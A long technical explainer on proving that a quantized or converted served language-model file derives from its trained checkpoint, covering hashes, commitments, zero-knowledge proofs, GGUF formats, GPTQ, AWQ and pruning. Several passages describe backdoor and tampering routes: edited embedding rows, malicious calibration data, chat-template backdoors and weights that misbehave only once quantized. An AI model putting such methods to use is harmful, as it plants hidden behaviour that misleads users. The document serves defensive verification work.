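# Proving quantization and format conversion between a trained checkpoint and a served model

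## From trained checkpoint to served weights: what has to be proved

Training a large language model produces numbers called weights, which the developer saves in a set of files called a checkpoint. Servers rarely run the final checkpoint directly. First, the developer, or quite often an unaffiliated person who has downloaded the model, rewrites the weights in smaller number formats, sometimes removes parts of the network, and packs the result into a new file for the program that will run it. This saves memory and money, but it also breaks the chain of evidence, because any signature, hash or cryptographic proof about the checkpoint applies only to its exact bytes, and the server loads different ones.

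Repairing the chain means proving that the server's bytes came from the checkpoint by a stated procedure. The source weights are the full-precision weights that go into the procedure. The served file is the output, which contains the converted weights and metadata and is loaded by an inference program. Conversion covers every step in between: casting, pruning, quantizing, and repacking.

### One model on its way to the server

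The documentation for *quantize*, the conversion tool in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, uses Llama 3.1 8B as its worked example. The user first downloads the checkpoint of this Meta model, which has about eight billion weights. It comes as four large files, or shards, with a configuration file and the tokenizer, which is used to split text into the numbered pieces a model reads. A script then merges the shards into one file and casts the weights to 16 bits, meaning that it rewrites each weight in a 16-bit format and rounds any value the format can't represent exactly. The instructions for Alibaba's Qwen models follow the same steps with Qwen3-8B. That model was trained in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits and a very wide range, but the script writes the file in F16, which has 11 significant bits and a much narrower range. The cast leaves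 most weights unchanged, but it rounds a weight of one billionth to zero because the value is too small for F16.

The next two steps are optional. Pruning removes parts of the network. One example command in llama.cpp's documentation deletes layers 20, 21 and 22. Calibration runs the model on sample text and collects statistics on which weights matter most to its output. llama.cpp stores these statistics in an importance matrix, and its developers highly recommend using one.

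Quantization then replaces each weight with a low-bit integer code and gives every small group of weights a shared scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 gets the code 7, which the server later reads back as 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. The popular preset Q4_K_M uses about 4.9 bits per weight and shrinks Llama 3.1 8B from 32.1 GB, at four bytes per weight, to 4.9 GB.

The tool writes the result as a GGUF file, a format from ggml, the library that llama.cpp is built on. The file contains a header, a list of metadata entries, a list of tensors (the arrays of weights) with the number format of each, and then the weights. The metadata includes the tokenizer's vocabulary and, in most chat models, a chat template, which is a small script that puts a user's message into the format the model requires. The inference program reads only this file, not the checkpoint.

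### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that changes completely when the file changes at all. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", which differs by a single bit, gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can therefore recompute its hash and detect one altered byte among billions. But comparing hashes can't verify a converted file against its checkpoint. Quantization rewrites practically every byte, so the hash of an honest conversion resembles the checkpoint's hash no more than the hash of a tampered one does.

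A commitment is a short value that fixes data so that the owner cannot change the data later. The simplest kind is a hash. Cryptographers want commitments to be binding and hiding, as *Certified but Private* (2026) defines the terms. A commitment is binding if the owner cannot find different data that match it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. A hash alone is binding, but to hide data that somebody might guess, the owner mixes in a secret random number before hashing.

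A verifier often wants to see only one piece of the data, and a Merkle tree allows that. For a file of four blocks, the owner hashes each block, hashes the four results in pairs, and hashes the remaining two into a single root, which serves as the commitment. To show what block 3 contains, the owner provides block 3, the hash of block 4, and the joint hash of blocks 1 and 2, and anyone can recompute the root from these. The proof grows slowly with the number of blocks. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, count about 27 million blocks of 256 weights in a model with 7 billion weights, where proving the contents of one block takes 25 hashes, or about 800 bytes.

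Polynomial commitments treat the data as points on a curve. For example, the weights 3 and 5 define the line f(x) = 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. The owner commits to the line, the verifier picks a random point, say x = 10, and the owner answers 23 with a proof that the answer fits the commitment. If the owner had swapped the 5 for a 6, the line would be 3 + 3x, which equals 33 at x = 10. Two different lines meet at most once, so a random point nearly always exposes a swap. The same reasoning applies to polynomials that encode a whole weight matrix, so the verifier can test millions of weights together with one random point.

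### The claim and its inputs

With commitments on both ends, there is still a statement to make about what lies between them. Liu and Tsai's notation gives it a compact form:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

The served file Q is the output of the conversion procedure T on five inputs.

| Symbol | Input | For Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| W | source weights | the 16-bit GGUF file |
| θ | recipe: the number format of each tensor, with options such as layers to drop | Q4_K_M and any overrides |
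| C | calibration input | an importance matrix, or nothing |
| M | non-weight parts | tokenizer, chat template, other metadata |
| E | build environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type, floating-point settings |

Some of these inputs are outputs of earlier steps. For GGUF files, Liu and Tsai take W to be the 16-bit file that goes into quantization, so the cast that produced it from the developer's checkpoint is a separate conversion that needs its own evidence. The importance matrix is also an output, produced by running W on a body of text on a particular machine. The chain from the last training step to the server therefore has at least two links, or three if the origin of C must also be shown.

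Unlike the rest, E would not exist in exact arithmetic, because a mathematical function has the same output whatever machine evaluates it. Computers do most of this work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. In a three-digit decimal example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, since 1253.4 has too many digits to keep. Rounding at every step makes the result depend on the order of the steps. In BF16, whose 8 significant bits cannot hold 257, the sum 256 + 1 is 256. Adding 1 to 256 a hundred times therefore gives 256, but summing the hundred ones first and then adding 256 gives 356. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers whose true sum is zero and found 102 different totals.

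The compiler can also change the result, because it can translate "multiply, then add" into two operations that each round, or fuse them into one that rounds once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 in two steps, because the product rounds from 5.6088 to 5.61, and 0.0088 when fused. Both answers are legitimate. Liu and Tsai confirmed that this choice alone can change the bytes of a quantized file, so a complete statement of the claim has to mention E.

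### Why a signature on the served file is not enough

A signature on Q doesn't prove that Q was converted from W. The converter, meaning whoever runs T, hashes the served file and signs the hash, which shows a user only that the file came from the holder of a certain key. A converter who has planted a backdoor can produce an equally valid signature. Liu and Tsai point out that the developer usually signs W and a third party publishes Q. The user then has two valid signatures, one on each file, and nothing that connects them. Even if the developer signed both files, the user would have to take the developer's word that one was converted from the other.

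The file's metadata also doesn't prove which weights the file was converted from. ggml's standard fields for a model's origin hold web addresses and identifiers, but there is no field for a hash of the source weights. Anyone can write anything in these fields, and llama.cpp's own converter has an option to override metadata entries.

To show that the served weights Q came from the trained checkpoint W, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, rely on a hardware attestation of the conversion, or check a proof of it.

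### Arithmetic that a proof can handle

Floating point is awkward to handle in cryptographic proofs, so nearly all of them first replace it, usually with fixed-point numbers, which are integers read as multiples of a fixed fraction. In units of 1/65,536, the number 0.1 becomes the integer 6,554, which stands for about 0.100006. Sums of such integers are exact in any order, as long as they stay within the allowed range. Products must be rescaled. Multiplying 6,554 by itself gives 42,954,916 in units of 1/65,536², and dividing by 65,536 and rounding gives 655, or about 0.00999. Rounding error remains, but it occurs at a known place and follows a stated rule.

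Underneath, the proof works in a finite field: whole numbers that wrap around at some prime p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 is 13. Division exists but has nothing to do with fractions. Three divided by two is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps to 3. For quantization this is inconvenient, since quantizing consists largely of dividing and rounding. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express division as a multiplication that the verifier can check. To show that a divided by c gives b, rounded down, the prover supplies a remainder r such that

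a = b·c + r, with 0 ≤ r < c.

Dividing 17 by 5 gives a quotient b = 3 and a remainder r = 2. Modulo 97, a dishonest prover can instead claim b = 81 and r = 0, because 5 × 81 = 405, which also reduces to 17. A range check prevents this by proving that a secret integer lies within stated limits, here that b is at most 15. With r at most 4, 5b + r is then at most 79, which is below the modulus, so only the correct answer satisfies the equation. One way to build the check is to write b as four binary digits and require x(x − 1) = 0 for each digit x, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

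Values can still wrap around in the larger fields that real systems use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of that, so every relation in the proof comes with bounds that prevent wrapping.

Functions such as exponentials are harder to express with additions and multiplications, so provers use lookup arguments for them. The parties agree in advance on a table of correct input–output pairs. A tiny table for e^(−x), with outputs in hundredths, would hold (0, 100), (1, 37), (2, 14) and (3, 5). The prover then shows that every pair used in the secret computation occurs somewhere in the table, so (2, 14) passes and (2, 15) does not. The work required grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure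 for Verifiable AI*).

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces a verifier that a public statement is true while keeping secret the values that make it true, called the witness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) lists three properties such a proof must have: an honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a false statement is accepted with only negligible probability (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). Suppose a source weight is 47 in fixed-point units, the block scale is 10 and the served code is 5. The prover commits to the weight and shows that weight = 10 × 5 + r for some r between −5 and 4, using one multiplication and one range check. The verifier then knows that 5 is the correct rounding without seeing 47, although the published code itself reveals that the weight is between 45 and 54.

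Checking such proofs takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing them takes much longer. Xia and colleagues cite close to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass, a single run from input to output, through a model with 13 billion weights.

A proof of training applies these methods at an earlier stage, to show that committed weights result from a stated training procedure on committed data. For example, if a single weight is 2.00, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the proof must show that the new weight is 1.95 and that the gradient follows from the data. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer commits to the dataset, takes the order of examples from a public source of randomness, proves the update for each batch, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues,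 2024) merges the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof stays at 1.36 MB however long the training runs. Each step took 22 minutes to prove for an image classifier with 10 million weights. For language models, proofs of training have so far been feasible mainly for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the base weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step of such fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

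Liang and colleagues use "proof of training" more loosely in their subtitle, to mean a proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor picks after the commitment. Such a proof is useful evidence about the checkpoint and takes much less computation than proving the training itself, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced.

### What a proof of conversion can catch

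A served model can be harmful even if the claim Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E) has a convincing proof. Whether the proof helps depends on where the harm was introduced.

The converter may have departed from T, perhaps because a bug corrupted a tensor or someone edited a few codes on purpose. Even a small edit can change the model's answers. Liu and Tsai made small changes to one row of Qwen2.5-1.5B's embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". In such a case Q is not the output of T on the stated inputs, so the claim is false and no sound proof of it can exist. Proofs of conversion are meant to catch this failure. Recomputation also catches it, provided that honest converters all produce the same bytes.

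The converter may also have run T faithfully on a calibration input C chosen to do damage. The importance matrix shifts rounding errors from some weights to others, so a converter who computed it from carefully selected text could, in principle, shift them towards the weights behind a behaviour that users rely on. The proof would still succeed because the equation holds. The record does fix which C the converter used, and a suspicious party can study it if the converter makes it available. The recipe and the non-weight parts raise the same problem. Liu and Tsai cite backdoors that sit entirely in the chat template, and a conversion that faithfully copied such a template into the served file would still pass the proof.

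Finally, W may have been harmful from the start. Attackers have built full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. An honest conversion triggers this attack, so proving that the conversion was honest does not prevent it. A proof of training for W would help, because an attacker could no longer adjust the weights by hand after training. But the attacker could still poison the training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their system gives no protection against that.

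### Two separate questions

The remaining question is whether anyone can prove the conversion in practice, by recomputing it, running it on trusted hardware, or using a zero-knowledge proof. A proof about inference, the running of the finished model, does not prove the conversion. For example, according to Solberg, FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving a language model's outputs, starts from a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick. Its proofs concern a model derived from that release. Somebody would have to prove separately that the release is a faithful conversion of Meta's weights.

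The other question is whether the proof of training and the server use the same arithmetic. Even a perfect proof of conversion would not settle this. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured all work on integer or fixed-point versions of their models, and Liang and colleagues prove their results on an integer copy of the weights. Conversions for serving normally start from BF16 or F16. The number 0.1 becomes about 0.100006 when stored in units of 1/65,536 and about 0.100098 in BF16. Commitments to the two versions do not match, so a proof of how training produced the first does not connect to a proof of how a converter quantized the second, even if both proofs are flawless. Sable removes the mismatch at the serving end by having the server run the same integer function that the proof describes. Solberg notes that the statement being proved does not involve the BF16 checkpoint from which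 that function came.

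## How quantization, pruning and file conversion change the weights

Some conversions are reversible. If a converter only renamed the tensors, a verifier can restore the original names and compare the hash with the checkpoint's. Other conversions discard information, so many different checkpoints would produce the same served file. To check a conversion of this kind, a verifier has to know the exact rule the converter used to compute each number.

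### Lossless conversions and casts

Renaming tensors, reordering them, or splitting them across a different number of files does not change the weights. The COPY mode in llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp* copies the tensors without quantizing them. For Llama checkpoints, the llama.cpp conversion script also rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices in each attention layer, because llama.cpp's inference code pairs those rows differently. The rearrangement is fixed and easy to reverse.

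Some steps that look like repacking involve arithmetic. Mamba layers, which several recent models combine with attention, store one parameter as a logarithm. The conversion script replaces it with minus its exponential, and the last digit of an exponential can differ between mathematical libraries. Publishers also sometimes edit the configuration. IBM's *gguf* workflow, which converts the company's Granite models to GGUF files, changes "GraniteModel" to "GraniteForCausalLM" in the configuration of some vision models, because newer releases of the Transformers library write the wrong name. The edit doesn't change the weights, but anyone who repeats the conversion without it starts from a different input.

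Casting can be lossless too. llama.cpp's *Tensor Encoding Schemes* describes BF16 as a 32-bit floating-point number with the last 16 bits cut off. Casting BF16 to the 32-bit format F32 appends 16 zero bits, so it is always exact.

The cast from BF16 to F16 is exact only within F16's range. The largest F16 number is 65,504, so a weight of about 70,000 overflows to infinity. F16 can hold all 8 significant bits of a BF16 weight down to 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.0000076. Below that it holds fewer bits, and a weight of 2⁻³⁰ becomes zero. A verifier can reverse the cast if all of a model's weights lie within the exact range, but nobody can recover a weight that became zero.

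Casting from F32 to BF16 nearly always loses digits, and the result depends on the rounding rule. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart. Dropping the last 16 bits turns 1.006 into 1, while rounding to the nearest value turns it into 1.0078125.

### Rounding to the nearest code

The simplest kind of quantization divides each weight by a scale and rounds. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, give the formula for b-bit codes:

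s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1), code = round(x / s)

The last step clips any code outside the allowed range. For signed 4-bit codes, the divisor is 7. The largest magnitude among the eight weights below is 0.875, so their scale is 0.875 / 7 = 0.125.

| Weight x | x / s | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 7 | 7 | 0.875 | 0 |
| −0.40625 | −3.25 | −3 | −0.375 | 0.03125 |
| 0.15625 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.03125 |
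| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.125 | ±0.0625 |
| −0.609375 | −4.875 | −5 | −0.625 | −0.015625 |
| 0.265625 | 2.125 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.015625 |
| −0.109375 | −0.875 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.015625 |
| 0.4375 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The weight 0.0625 falls exactly halfway between two codes. Both restored values are off by 0.0625, so the choice depends on the rounding rule. The weight 0.4375 is also halfway between two codes, but the two most common rules (round ties away from zero, or round them to the nearest even number) both give 4.

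The quantization code in ggml rounds ties in three different ways. The 8-bit format Q8_0 uses the C function roundf, which rounds ties away from zero. The newer low-bit formats, whose names contain a K, use a faster method. They add 12,582,912, a number so large that neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values there are exactly 1 apart, so the processor has to round the sum to a whole number, and it rounds ties to the even one. The older 4-bit format Q4_0 adds 8.5, drops the fraction and treats the result as a code offset by 8, which rounds ties upwards.

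| Value to round | Q8_0 | K formats | Q4_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Q4_0 also chooses its scale differently. Signed 4-bit codes run from −8 to 7, and Yoon and colleagues' formula never uses −8. Q4_0 sets the scale to the weight of largest magnitude, with its sign, divided by −8, so this weight always gets the code −8. For the eight weights, the scale becomes −0.109375 and the codes are −8, 4, −1, −1, 6, −2, 1 and −4. Every code differs from the one in the table, although both methods round to the nearest 4-bit code and are about equally accurate (the squared errors sum to 0.0098 for Q4_0 and 0.0105 for the table). A claim that somebody "rounded the model to 4 bits" is therefore too vague to check.

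### GGUF's Q8_0 format

Q8_0 handles weights in blocks of 32. For each block, ggml finds the largest magnitude, divides it by 127 to get the block scale, multiplies every weight by the scale's reciprocal, and rounds. If the eight weights belonged to a block whose largest magnitude was 0.875, their codes would be 127, −59, 23, 9, −88, 39, −16 and 64. The last code is rounded from 63.5, a tie that occurs in this format whenever a weight is exactly half the size of the largest one.

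A block uses 32 × 8 bits for the codes and 16 bits for the scale, or 8.5 bits per weight. The whole Llama 3.1 8B file averages 8.5008, according to llama.cpp, because a few small tensors stay in higher precision. On Llama 3 8B, the developers measured a tiny rise of 0.0026 in perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

The program computes the codes with the 32-bit scale but stores the scale in F16, and the server uses the stored one. The two scales can differ by nearly 0.05%. A weight at 100.48 steps gets the code 100, but if the stored scale is 0.04% smaller, the weight lies at 100.52 of the server's steps and 101 would have been closer. So a correctly quantized Q8_0 file can contain codes that are not the nearest ones under its stored scales. A rule for checking the file has to allow for this or use the 32-bit scale.

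### GGUF's Q4_K format

Q4_K groups 256 weights into a superblock and divides the superblock into eight sub-blocks of 32. Each sub-block has a scale and a minimum, and its codes run from 0 to 15. The server restores a weight as

w ≈ (d × a) × code − (dmin × b)

where a and b are 6-bit integers for the sub-block and d and dmin are F16 numbers for the whole superblock. The documentation from Modular's *block_Q4_K* lists the same fields. They confirm the usual figure of 4.5 bits per weight:

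| Field | Bits |
|---|---|
| 256 codes of 4 bits | 1,024 |
| 8 scales and 8 minimums of 6 bits | 96 |
| d and dmin, 16 bits each | 32 |
| Total | 1,152, or 4.5 × 256 |

The minimum helps because weights in a sub-block are rarely spread evenly around zero. The eight weights in the example run from −0.609375 to 0.875. If the lowest gets code 0 and the highest gets code 15, the step is about 0.099 and the codes are 15, 2, 8, 7, 0, 9, 5 and 11. The squared errors add up to 0.0031 instead of 0.0105.

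A better scale and minimum exist even for these same codes. The restored weights lie on a straight line, s × code + m, and statistics has a standard formula for the line that fits a set of points best. ggml minimizes the weighted error

Σ v (s·q + m − x)²

where x is a weight, q its code, and v a number that expresses how much an error in that weight matters. With V for the sum of all the v, the best line has

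s = (V·Σvqx − Σvx·Σvq) / (V·Σvq² − (Σvq)²), m = (Σvx − s·Σvq) / V

With equal v, fitting the eight weights gives s ≈ 0.0974 and m ≈ −0.610. This reduces the squared errors to 0.0017 without changing any code.

ggml can't know in advance which codes will allow the best line, so it tries several sets. It starts with 15 steps between the lowest and highest weight. Then it rounds the weights again with the range divided into 14.0 steps, 14.1 steps and so on up to 16.0, clips the codes to 0–15, fits a line each time, and keeps a candidate only if its error is strictly lower than the best so far. That makes 21 trials for every 32 weights. The program also forbids a minimum above zero, so a sub-block of positive weights counts up from zero. IBM's documentation labels the K formats "k-means", the name of a clustering method, but this code does no clustering.

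The search yields eight scales and eight minimums for the superblock, and the program then quantizes these too. If the largest scale is 0.0126, then d is 0.0126 / 63 = 0.0002. A sub-block whose best scale was 0.00508 gets a = 25, since 0.00508 / 0.0002 is 25.4, and its scale becomes 0.0050. The program then recomputes all the codes with the rounded scales and minimums. Unlike in Q8_0, each final code is therefore rounded under the scale that the server will use.

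But it is much harder to reproduce. Two trial scales can have almost equal errors, and each error is a sum of 32 rounded terms. As Liu and Tsai explain, differences in how machines round those sums can change which scale is chosen, and a new scale can change any code in the sub-block.

### The importance matrix

A layer multiplies each weight by an input, called an activation, and adds up the products. An error of 0.01 in a weight therefore changes the output by 0.1 when the activation is 10, but by only 0.001 when it is 0.1. Careful rounding helps most where the activations are large.

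To fill the importance matrix, the tool llama-imatrix adds up the squares of the activations that the sample text produces at each column of a weight matrix. It also counts them, so that the quantizer can work with averages. A discussion among llama.cpp's developers points out that the tool ignores the model's weights when it computes these statistics. The quantizer brings the two together later. For Q4_K it sets

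v = h × √(σ² + x²)

where h is the importance of the column and σ² is twice the mean square of the 256 weights in the superblock. Without an importance matrix, v is the root mean square of the sub-block's weights plus the magnitude of x, so larger weights count for somewhat more.

The same source weights can produce different codes, depending on how much the error in each weight counts in the search for a scale. For example, at a scale of 0.10, the weights 0.70 and 0.26 become the codes 7 and 3, which restore 0.70 and 0.30. At a scale of 0.13, they become 5 and 2, which restore 0.65 and 0.26. The total squared errors are 0.0016 and 0.0025, so the search picks 0.10. If the squared error in the second weight counts four times as much, the totals become 0.0064 and 0.0025, and the search picks 0.13, which changes both codes.

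With the matrix, ggml also searches 37 scales instead of 21, between 14.1 and 15.9 steps, and runs a similar search when it rounds the superblock's scales and minimums. Q8_0 doesn't use the matrix.

The same text can produce different matrices, because llama.cpp lets the user skip the beginning of the text, limit the number of chunks, and move the computation to a graphics processor. The quantized file has metadata entries for the matrix file and the dataset, but identifying the numbers in the matrix requires the matrix itself or its hash.

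### Why the label Q4_K_M leaves the recipe open

Q4_K is a tensor format, while Q4_K_M is a preset that mixes formats across a whole model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preset puts about a fifth of the weights in Q6_K, which takes 6.56 bits per weight, and nearly all the rest in Q4_K, which takes 4.5. The file therefore averages 4.89 bits per weight.

Rules in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp* sort tensors into broad categories and determine the format for each one. A user in llama.cpp's *explanation of the choice behind selective quantization + IQ quant grid* describes the rules as empirical heuristics that depend on the layer number and the chosen preset, and recommends editing the source file to try other mixtures. K formats also need rows whose length is a multiple of 256, and llama.cpp substitutes another format for tensors that don't meet this requirement. A new release can change any of these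 rules without changing the preset's name.

The user can also override them. One example command in the manual specifies Q4_K_M but sets the output tensor to Q5_K and the token embeddings to Q3_K. Another sets the attention keys in odd layers to Q5_K and the attention queries in even layers to Q3_K. The --pure option replaces the mix with one format throughout. A publisher could truthfully say that each resulting file was made with a command that specified "q4_k_m".

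Some popular files depart from the preset. Liu and Tsai examined Q4_K_M files for three Qwen3.5 models, which combine attention with layers similar to Mamba's. The publisher had kept the tensors of the Mamba-like layers in F32 and raised others to Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0. In each model, 75 to 100 tensors differed in format from the standard preset, but the model's web page mentioned only "Q4_K_M". The same publisher had raised the attention tensors in IBM's granite-4.2-3b to Q5_K and Q6_K. The file for the older Qwen2.5-7B matched the preset.

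A verifier can copy the full recipe from the GGUF file's list of tensors. But the person making the claim should state it separately, since otherwise the verifier takes part of the specification from the file under test. They also have to state it for each file, because IBM's workflow, for example, produces 15 versions of each Granite language model, each with its own recipe.

### GPTQ and AWQ

In the GGUF formats, an error in one block does not affect the codes in another, even with an importance matrix. GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2022) instead rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel part of the error.

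For a layer with calibration inputs X, where each column of X holds the activations for one token, GPTQ first computes H = 2XXᵀ. This matrix records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. After rounding weight number i, GPTQ changes each remaining weight j in the same row by

Δw_j = −(w_i − ŵ_i) × [H⁻¹]_ji / [H⁻¹]_ii

where ŵ_i is the rounded value. It then removes i from H⁻¹ and moves on.

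Suppose a row has two weights, 2.4 and 1.3, and only whole numbers are available. Both inputs have a mean square of 1, and the mean of their product is 0.9, so they are nearly always large or small together. Rounding to nearest gives 2 and 1. Both weights decrease, so their errors usually add up in the output. GPTQ rounds 2.4 to 2 and adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the other weight, which becomes 1.66 and rounds to 2. Although 2 is further from 1.3 than 1 is, the mean squared error of the output falls from 0.466 to 0.146.

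A verifier can't confirm a GPTQ code from the source weight and the block scale alone, and a correct code can look like a mistake, because the code also depends on every earlier rounding in the row and on H. Rows are independent of each other once H is known, but layers usually depend on earlier layers because GPTQ computes each layer's calibration inputs by running the calibration text through the layers it has already quantized. GPTQ also inverts H, a large matrix, in floating point, after adding a small constant to the diagonal to keep the inversion stable. The claim being proved should specify that constant, the column order and the calibration text.

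AWQ, by Lin and colleagues (2024), also uses activations but doesn't pass errors along. It multiplies the weights in important columns by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, so that without rounding the output would be the same:

w·a = (w·f) × (a / f)

A weight of 0.14 in a group with a scale of 0.1 gets code 1 and is restored as 0.1, an error of 0.04. Multiplying the weight by 2 before quantization gives 0.28, which gets code 3. The server then effectively uses 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, an error of 0.01. This works as long as the larger weight doesn't increase the group's scale.

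AWQ multiplies each column of weights by a factor f = A^α, where A is the average magnitude of the column's activations. For each layer, it tries about 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the calibration text. Each group of weights can then be rounded separately. Converters usually fold the compensating division by f into the preceding tensor, often the weights of a normalization layer, so even tensors that stay in 16 bits no longer match the checkpoint.

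### Pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. At 50%, it keeps 0.875, −0.609375, 0.4375 and −0.40625 of the eight weights and removes the other four. The procedure only compares numbers, so floating-point rounding does not affect it. However, BF16 has fewer than 33,000 distinct magnitudes, so in a tensor with millions of weights, many will have exactly the cutoff magnitude. If only some of these tied weights must be removed, the order in which the program sorts equal values determines which ones.

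Scattered zeros save little time on a graphics processor, but Nvidia's processors can skip zeros that follow a 2:4 pattern, where at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. The file stores two weights per group and a 2-bit position for each, so a group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64. In the example, keeping the two largest weights in each group gives the same result as before. Other weights can give a different result, because a group with three large weights has to lose one. The 2:4 pattern does allow each group to be checked separately.

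Wanda, by Sun and colleagues (2023), takes activations into account. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the overall size of its inputs,

score = |w_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

and removes the lowest scores in each row. If the activations for 0.265625 are four times as large as the others, its score is 1.0625 to 0.4375's 0.4375. Under the 2:4 pattern, Wanda then keeps 0.265625 and removes 0.4375. The surviving weights stay exactly as they were, so a verifier can quickly confirm that every nonzero weight in the output matches the source. Confirming that the right ones survived requires the calibration text.

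SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also changes the weights it keeps. It uses the same matrix H as GPTQ, removes weights with a low value of w_i² / [H⁻¹]_ii, and adjusts the remaining weights by GPTQ's formula with ŵ_i = 0. The adjustment brings the output closer to the original model's, but nearly every weight changes, so the simple comparison with the source no longer works.

Removing whole layers is easier to check than any of these, because the remaining layers keep their weights until the quantizer gets to them.

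### Changes when the server loads the file

Some programs convert the weights again after reading the served file. On certain processors, llama.cpp interleaves the rows of Q4_0 tensors so that one instruction can work on several rows, which rearranges the quantized values in memory without changing them. Other programs do change the values. The bitsandbytes library can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loads them, and the inference server vLLM can do the same with an 8-bit floating-point format. The file on disk is still the 16-bit one, so its hash doesn't cover the weights the model runs with, and the loader's version and settings are part of the conversion too.

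Yoon and colleagues describe two ways to set the scales for quantizing activations. Static quantization fixes them in advance from calibration samples, while dynamic quantization computes them from the activations at run time. Static scales are stored in the served model, so a proof of conversion has to show where they came from. Dynamic scales depend on each prompt, so proofs of inference have to cover them instead.

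### What each conversion needs

| Conversion | Inputs besides source weights | Calibration data | Independent blocks | Where floating-point choices enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, reordering, resharding | Names and layout | No | Yes | Nowhere |
| BF16 to F32 | None | No | Yes, every weight | Nowhere |
| BF16 to F16, F32 to BF16 | Rounding rule | No | Yes, every weight | The final rounding |
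| Q8_0 | Tie rule | No | Yes, 32 weights | Scale, reciprocal, product |
| Q4_K, no importance matrix | Search settings | No | Yes, 256 weights | Error sums in the scale search |
| Q4_K with importance matrix | Search settings, importance matrix | Yes | Yes, once the matrix is fixed | Error sums, and the matrix itself |
| GPTQ | Scales, column order, diagonal constant | Yes | No; rows only, for a fixed H | H, its inverse, every adjustment |
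| AWQ | Values of α to try | Yes | Only after the factors are fixed | Activation averages, output errors, rescaling |
| Magnitude pruning | Share to remove, tie rule | No | No, one cutoff per tensor | Nowhere |
| 2:4 by magnitude | Tie rule | No | Yes, 4 weights | Nowhere |
| Wanda | Share or pattern, tie rule | Yes | Yes, each row | Activation sizes and scores |
| SparseGPT | Share or pattern, diagonal constant | Yes | No; rows only, for a fixed H | H, its inverse, every adjustment |
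| 8-bit cast at load time | Loader version and settings | Usually no | Depends on the loader | Scales and rounding on the server |

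## Recomputing the conversion and comparing the bytes

The most direct way to check a conversion is to do it again. A verifier downloads the source weights, runs the same program with the same settings, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the served file. If the two match, the served file is the output of the stated conversion, no matter who made it. This method, called re-derivation, needs no special hardware and no cryptography beyond a hash function. The verifier does need the source weights, so it suits cases where the weights are public or the developer trusts the verifier with secret ones.

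### Reproducible software builds

Software developers faced the same problem long before anyone quantized a language model. Most people run a compiled program, not the source code that others can inspect. A signature on the program shows who released it but not which source code it came from. The Reproducible Builds project aimed to let anyone compile the source again and get the same bytes. According to Liu and Tsai, this took about a decade of engineering. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, now pass a test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions.

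Many differences between two builds are incidental. The compiler may write the time of day or the working folder's name into the program, for example. Developers can remove such details or replace them with fixed values. For the rest of the build environment, they can either change the build so that the environment no longer affects the output, or record the environment so that others can recreate it. Debian records it in a small file for each package.

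Removing details that can be safely deleted, such as timestamps, does little to make two copies of a quantized model match. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same source file on two machines, the metadata was identical and all the differences were in the weights, which a rebuilder can't delete. The remaining options are to make every machine compute the same weights or to record the environment.

### One possible output

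Suppose the source weights W, the recipe θ, the calibration input C and the non-weight parts M are fixed, and only the build environment E varies. Re-derivation works best if the set

{ T(W, θ, C, M; E) : E is an environment that checkers use }

contains exactly one file. Any difference, even a single bit, then shows that the served file is not the output of T on the stated inputs. One honest rebuilder is enough to discover this, and everyone else can rely on the rebuilder's published result. If the set contains two files, a mismatch could mean tampering or just a different compiler.

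If the conversion has only a few possible outputs, a verifier can also produce all of them and accept the served file if it is identical to any one. To choose which environments to try, the verifier needs a record of E or good guesses.

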